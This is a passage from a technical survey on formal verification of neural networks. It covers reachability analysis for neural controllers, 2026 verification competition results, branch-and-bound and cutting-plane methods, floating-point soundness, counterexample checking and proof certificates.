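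DiffReach keeps only linear terms and a few products of a linear term and time. This gives every Taylor model a fixed size, which suits graphics processors. On one graphics processor, it took 0.14 seconds to enclose the motion of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and 0.20 seconds for a group of six quadrotors with 72 in total. Over 100 steps, the group's enclosure was on average 1.37 times as large in the position coordinates as the region covered by 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can only underestimate the reachable set, so the true excess was probably smaller.

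When Shen and Chou extended their continuous-time quadrotor test to five times the original length, 42% of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting the initial set reduced this to 24%.

### Taylor or Chebyshev polynomials

Tools traditionally build these polynomials from Taylor series, which match a function closely at the centre of an interval. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, November 2026) showed that this method fails on wide intervals for the sigmoid and similar functions. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its centre to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For the sigmoid centred at 0, that distance is π. If the interval extends further than π from the centre, adding more terms eventually increases the error.

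A Chebyshev polynomial matches the function at points spread over the whole interval. The largest errors for the sigmoid on [-4, 4] are:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid never leaves the range from 0 to 1, so the Taylor polynomial is useless here. The problem gets worse for steeper sigmoids, which controllers use to switch smoothly between two modes. Making the sigmoid ten times as steep lowers the Taylor limit from π to about 0.31. The limit is lowest when the interval is centred on the switching point.

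The change is easy to make because it affects only the formula for the polynomial and its error bound. Xie and Alanwar report that the Chebyshev version proved some closed-loop properties that the Taylor version left undecided. The two versions give identical results for polynomial systems. For sines, cosines and exponentials, the Chebyshev version can handle intervals at most about twice as wide as the Taylor version can. Their certificates cover a system that moves in discrete steps, so a proof about continuous motion would need further error bounds for the motion within each step.

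### The 2026 competition for control systems

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for verifying dynamical systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, including cars, pendulums, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. All the tools ran on the same server, but the organisers don't rank them.

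CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN and splits the initial set where necessary. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physics and zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes in half-space form. None of the four is based on hybrid zonotopes, so the competition provides no evidence of how well that representation would perform.

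The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove some of the properties:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
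| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |

No tool was best on every problem. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, while JuliaReach needed 72 for the double pendulum and 240 for the cart. The last two rows show the effect of training. CORA verified the second controller, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the first.

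The tools also found real failures in a closed-loop relative of ACAS Xu, a benchmark in which nine networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested four initial climb rates. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the recommended accelerations, the aircraft avoids a near-collision for only two of the four rates. If the pilot always makes the worst choice, it does so for only one. These tests fix the pilot's strategy, so they don't cover a pilot who varies the response.

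Together, CORA and CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 queries that CORA attempted. The spacecraft query remained undecided, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear safety condition. The other open query involves a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run uses the network 500 times. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions.

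The results for immrax aren't directly comparable with those of the other tools, because it models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation. Both results can be right, since the two loops behave differently. For the attitude-control benchmark, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, but the text describes it as a proof.

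The benchmarks and server were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main improvement was speed, as JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. All the controllers are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas PRIMA had already handled single passes through networks of more than 100,000 neurons by 2022.

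## Using these sets in a verifier and checking its answer

A verifier usually combines several of the sets from the earlier sections, trying fast methods first and slower ones on the queries left unresolved. A user can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a "proved" verdict has no such simple test, so developers need other ways to catch false proofs.

### Branch and bound

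Most verifiers go through roughly these steps:

1. Search for a counterexample, by running the network on random inputs or by following its gradient towards the unsafe set.
2. Enclose the outputs with a fast method, such as intervals, zonotopes or backward substitution.
3. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, compute a tighter one, for example with linear programs or joint constraints.
4. If that fails too, split the query into two smaller ones and repeat the steps for each.

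The verifier uses branch and bound. It keeps a list of open subproblems, removes each one that it proves, and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

In the running example, step 1 is enough to disprove y₁ ≤ 1.5, because the input (1, 0) gives y₁ = 2. The property y₁ ≤ 2.5 has no counterexample, but intervals bound y₁ only by 4, and zonotopes and triangles only by 3, so a verifier without joint constraints has to split to prove it.

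Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, a₁ is 0, so y₁ ≤ 1 + z₂/2 ≤ 2 and this half is proved. Where z₁ ≥ 0, a₁ equals z₁, but the triangle still allows a₂ = 1 at the input (1, 1), where z₂ = 0. The bound there is 2 + 1 = 3, so the overall bound hasn't improved. Splitting this half on the sign of z₂ gives y₁ = 2x₁ in one part and y₁ = x₁ + x₂ in the other, and both are at most 2.

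This takes three subproblems, whereas exact path enumeration visits four pieces. The difference can be much larger in a big network, where an enclosure may settle a subproblem while hundreds of neurons are still unstable.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, stops after step 3. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. The best tools proved all 139.

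### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input box. If we cut the square at x₁ = 0 and then cut the right half at x₁ = 0.5, the triangle relaxation bounds y₁ by 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 on the three pieces, which also proves the property. But no finite number of such cuts would bring the bound down to exactly 2, because some box always contains the corner (1, 1), and z₂ takes both signs inside that box. Splitting on neurons gives the exact answer once no unstable neurons remain.

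Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs. One cut narrows the ranges of most neurons, and each piece is again a box, so every enclosure method still works. Input splitting also works with curved activations. But halving every input once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and 2³⁰⁷² for a 32 × 32 colour image. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

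A neuron split leaves a region that usually isn't a box, and backward substitution can give a loose bound there because it maximises over the whole input box. For example, in the quarter where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, y₂ = −z₂ = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 0. Backward substitution maximises x₂ − x₁ over the whole square and gets 2, at the input (-1, 1), which is outside the quarter.

β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, solves this with a penalty. Since z₂ is never negative in the quarter, adding βz₂ for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the function there, so the new maximum is still a valid bound. With β = 1 the sum is 0 everywhere, which gives the exact bound. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient steps, without solving a linear program.

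Neuron splitting gets harder with more unstable neurons. The program ReluSplitter tests this by adding unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. For example, if z always lies in [1, 3], replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) adds two unstable neurons. On a benchmark of 120 original and rewritten queries, the two best tools of 2026 each settled all 120, PyRAT settled 94 and NNV settled 57.

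### What each verifier propagates

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, propagates stars. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which the centre and basis vectors of a star can also be images, videos or the data on a graph. In the competition, NNV first samples inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star that skips some of the linear programs, then a tighter star, and finally the exact method.

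Tumlin and colleagues compared these modes on the third and fourth ACAS Xu properties, with 20 networks each and a limit of 15 minutes per query:

| Mode | Proved | Violated | Undecided or out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 17 | 6 | 17 | 58 to 84 s |
| One star with triangles | 19 | 6 | 15 | 0.7 to 0.9 s |
| Relaxed star | 2 | 4 | 34 | 0.3 s |

A single star proved slightly more than the exact method and was much faster. The relaxed star saved too little time on these queries to justify its loss of precision.

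nnenum, the path enumeration tool from the section on splitting, also propagates stars. It now tries several levels of enclosure before it splits, from zonotopes and single pairs of lines up to stars. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, propagates several kinds of zonotope. Because zonotopes can share coefficients, it can also check properties that relate two networks or two inputs, which the competition's file format allowed for the first time in 2026.

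CORA also propagates zonotopes, and it uses the shared coefficients to shrink the input set, as *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes. In the running example, the output zonotope gives y₁ = x₁ + 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂. The two error terms add at most 1, so y₁ can exceed 2.5 only if x₁ > 0.5, and CORA can discard all other inputs. On the strip that remains, z₁ and z₂ range from -0.5 to 2, and a new zonotope bounds y₁ by 2.4, which proves the property without any split.

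This step reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on ACAS Xu and from 4,402 to 1,529 on safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. Each round took longer, but the longest run time on ACAS Xu still fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

CORA also uses the same zonotope to look for counterexamples. It finds the coefficients at which the zonotope extends furthest into the unsafe set and runs the network on the corresponding input. In the first 50 rounds on safeNLP, this found 647 violations, compared with 257 for a simple gradient attack. When CORA has to split, it picks the input or neuron that seems likely to shrink the output zonotope most.

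α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, uses backward substitution instead of a set and adjusts the slopes α and the penalties β together. Graphics processors are good at this kind of computation, and one processor can bound many subproblems at once. On small networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

### Cutting planes

Joint constraints can tighten these fast bounds without solving a linear program. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that removes part of the relaxed region but none of the network's true values. GCP-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles general cuts, treats each cut like a split constraint and gives it its own penalty.

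The joint hull of the running example gave the inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. The right side minus the left side is never negative, so we can add μ times this difference to y₁ for any μ ≥ 0:

y₁ ≤ (1 − μ)(a₁ + a₂) + μ(1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2).

For μ between 0 and 1, substituting the usual upper lines gives y₁ ≤ 2 + x₁ − μ, which is at most 3 − μ. Gradient steps can therefore raise μ from 0 to 1 and lower the bound from 3 to 2. Setting μ = ½ is enough to prove y₁ ≤ 2.5. PRIMA had to solve a linear program to use the same inequality.

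Finding good cuts can also be slow. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe, in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, a method called BICCOS that derives cuts from subproblems the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has proved the quarter where both neurons are active. Any counterexample must then have at least one of the two inactive. In the mixed-integer encoding from the first section, a switch t is 0 for an active neuron and 1 for an inactive one, so the cut is t₁ + t₂ ≥ 1.

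The encoding also contains a₁ ≤ 2(1 − t₁) and a₂ ≤ 2(1 − t₂). Adding these gives y₁ ≤ 4 − 2(t₁ + t₂), and the cut limits the right-hand side to at most 2. Proving one quarter is therefore enough to prove the other three. The bound still holds if the switches can take fractional values, so proving it doesn't require a search through the sign patterns.

In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that are already safe and tightens the neurons' ranges in the rest. They report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time in one application to control systems.

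### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total, and the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points. The table shows how many queries seven of the tools settled on five benchmarks:

| Place and tool | Total score | ACAS Xu (186) | Lattice networks (32) | CIFAR-100 (200) | Tiny ImageNet (200) | VGG-16 (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
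| 1. α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 186 | 32 | 160 | 177 | 18 |
| 2. Vibecheck | 2,279 | 186 | 32 | 158 | 178 | 16 |
| 3. PyRAT | 1,814 | 186 | 32 | 119 | 110 | 15 |
| 4. NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 183 | 32 | 137 | 136 | 15 |
| 5. NNV | 1,150 | 177 | 20 | 105 | 90 | – |
| 6. CORA | 1,056 | 184 | 31 | – | – | – |
| 11. nnenum | 489 | 183 | 14 | – | – | – |

A dash means the tool didn't enter the benchmark or settled nothing on it. The last three columns cover image classifiers. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and VGG-16 has 138 million.

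On ACAS Xu, zonotopes and stars do about as well as linear bound propagation. Using zonotopes, PyRAT also settled every problem on the lattice networks, which have only two inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry designed special algorithms for such networks, but four of the general-purpose tools in the table can now solve problems of this size without them.

On the large image classifiers, α,β-CROWN clearly beats the tools that mainly use geometric sets. One likely reason is that a zonotope gains a generator for every unstable neuron, while backward substitution stores only the lines. Backward substitution can also adjust the slopes of these lines to suit the property. Geometric sets can still work on large networks, since PyRAT settled 15 of the 18 queries on VGG-16. The ranking compares whole programs, so differences in splitting, hardware and programming effort also affect it. For instance, nnenum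 ran without a graphics processor and entered only 12 benchmarks.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, made the most surprising entry, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, stars, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It came close to a tool that a large team had developed for years and received no penalties for wrong answers. Most of its parts are published methods, so its result suggests combining them well matters more than choosing the best single shape.

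Even the best tools can't settle some queries in the time allowed. One benchmark uses image classifiers that were trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it ran out of time on 5% of them. The author then chose 60 queries, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33.

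### Rounding errors

Most proofs are about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. A method may therefore correctly bound the exact output while the rounded output lies outside the bound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that no leading verifier they know of guarantees the safety of the deployed network.

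For example, suppose a neuron computes x + 10⁸ − 10⁸, which is exactly x. Near 10⁸, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. For x = 1, a computer that adds from left to right therefore rounds the first sum to 10⁸ and returns 0, while one that adds the two large numbers first returns 1. Whether a property such as "the output is at least 0.5 when x = 1" holds thus depends on the order of addition. *TAO* (2025) notes that this order can vary between software, processors and even runs, so it accepts a network's result if the result lies within a tolerance computed for each operation.

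The usual remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This covers the verifier's own rounding errors, but not necessarily those of the deployed network. In the example, a verifier that adds the large numbers first gets exactly 1, with nothing to round, while the deployed network may return 0. Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness.

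A safer bound covers every order of addition. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error of a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. In the example this is about 36, which covers the difference between 0 and 1. This bound can be too large to be useful, but it is usually tiny in networks with moderate weights.

Rounding-safe arithmetic requires special code. Serre, Müller and colleagues wrote their own GPU functions for it in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its CPU calculations. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between verifiers that are sound in theory and their implementations.

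Another option is to verify the program itself with a general software verifier, which analyzes the actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight such verifiers on 912 new problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

Rounding also affects stored weights. NNV3 can propagate a star whose coefficients include small changes to the weights. Storing one layer of a digit classifier in 8 bits can change each of the layer's weights by up to 0.2% of their range. NNV3 proved for 69 of 100 images that no such change alters the label, while an earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 doesn't yet model the low-precision arithmetic that a network stored in 8 bits would use.

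### Rerunning counterexamples

A counterexample should be easy to check, but when its output is close to the boundary, the result can depend on the hardware. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two rankings. In one they allowed no tolerance, and in the other they accepted counterexamples whose outputs were within 10⁻⁶ of a violation.

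With the small tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and these contradicted other tools' proofs. The number of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. Some of those proofs may have been correct for the original property, because a tolerance changes what counts as a violation. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, for example, the input (1, 0) would count as a violation of y₁ ≤ 2.00005, although its output is 2.

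The 2026 rules avoid this. The organisers rerun every counterexample with fixed software, and its input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and can refute another tool's proof. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof.

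Many of the penalties in 2026 probably came from rejected counterexamples. On safeNLP, where 662 properties are false, NeuralSAT found 573 valid counterexamples and received 86 penalties. The total of 659 is close to 662, so for most of the penalised queries NeuralSAT probably found a violation but reported an input that failed the check. The penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to 0. Agate, which came last, received 955 penalties, partly because a late bug damaged its counterexamples.

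### Solver tolerances and bugs

False proofs are more dangerous than rejected counterexamples. Many verifiers prove a subproblem by showing that its constraints have no solution, so a solver that wrongly reports "infeasible" produces a false proof. This happened to Marabou in 2024 on vision transformer networks. Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team found the problem and that the commercial solver Gurobi could return "infeasible" where counterexamples were expected.

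Programming errors can have the same effect. For instance, a program that copied the misprinted constant mentioned in the section on enclosures would compute an empty star for the running example.

We can test for such errors by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every intermediate value lies in the set computed for its layer. For example, the input (1, 0) gives the hidden values (1, 1), which an empty star doesn't contain. ACT, another entrant in 2026, includes such a test. Passing the test doesn't prove that the verifier is sound, because an error may affect only inputs outside the sample.

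Benchmarks with known answers test whether a verifier's final verdict is correct. One, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 random logic puzzles as networks, in a way similar to the encoding in the section on hardness. Half of the puzzles have solutions. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer tool called Bright got all 100 right. CORA got 99 right and one wrong.

SoundnessBench uses networks in which the designers have hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks seldom find. A verifier can't score well by answering "proved" whenever its attack fails. The results on its 60 queries were:

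| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it left those queries undecided, as a sound tool should.

On most other benchmarks, the organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries on a benchmark of vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its answers may be right, but they need independent confirmation because ACT had ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Since false proofs can go undetected, Vibecheck's clean record is encouraging but doesn't prove that its AI-written code is sound.

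### Probabilistic reachable sets

NNV3 also has a mode for networks that are too large for its sound methods. It fits a simpler model to the network and measures the model's errors on random inputs. It then enlarges the model's output set to cover nearly all of those errors. The result is a star, which NNV3 checks against the unsafe set in the usual way.

This star may leave out some outputs, so it isn't an enclosure. Tumlin and colleagues guarantee, with at least 99.9% confidence, that the output for a new random input lies in the star with probability at least 99.9%. The confidence refers to the random choice of inputs used to measure the errors.

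If more than 0.1% of inputs had outputs outside a fixed set, the chance that 6,905 random inputs all had outputs inside it would be below 0.1%. NNV3 uses 9,230 samples, which is enough for the same guarantee even if one output falls outside the set. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network. The whole analysis took about two minutes for each of three properties of an object detector.

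The guarantee does little to rule out rare failures. In the running example, the property y₁ ≤ 1.998 is false, but only 0.05% of the input square violates it. A set with 99.9% coverage could omit all the violating outputs, and the tool would then report the property as verified. This may be acceptable for random sensor noise, but an attacker who chooses the input can look for those failures. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

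NNV3 reports "unsat" in this mode, just as it does for a proof. NNV's developers say they also used a probabilistic method in the competition, so some of NNV's "proofs" on large networks may have only this weaker guarantee. SobolBox's positive verdicts don't even have a stated probability. Verifiers should label these results differently from proofs.

### Proof certificates

A verifier can avoid the need for trust by writing down its proof for a second program to check. The organisers of the competition hope to require such certificates eventually. For branch and bound, a certificate can list the final subproblems with a short calculation for each. In the running example there are three:

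- Where z₁ ≤ 0, y₁ = a₂ ≤ 1 + z₂/2 = 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 2.
- Where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- Where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, y₁ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every input, that the line used for a₂ lies above the ReLU, and that the inequalities are combined correctly. It can use exact fractions, so solver tolerances don't affect the result. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits. If a bug in the search program produces a faulty proof, the checker will reject it.

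A cut needs its own justification. Testing the four corners of the diamond is enough to check a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2, as with WraLU's inequalities, and the inequality holds at all four. With this cut, the certificate needs only one line, y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2.

Certificates can be large, since they need an entry for every final subproblem, and some true properties probably have no short proof in any format (see the section on hardness). A certificate for the network in exact arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. In the running example, 32-bit rounding changes y₁ by less than a millionth, which is far smaller than the bound's margin of 0.5.
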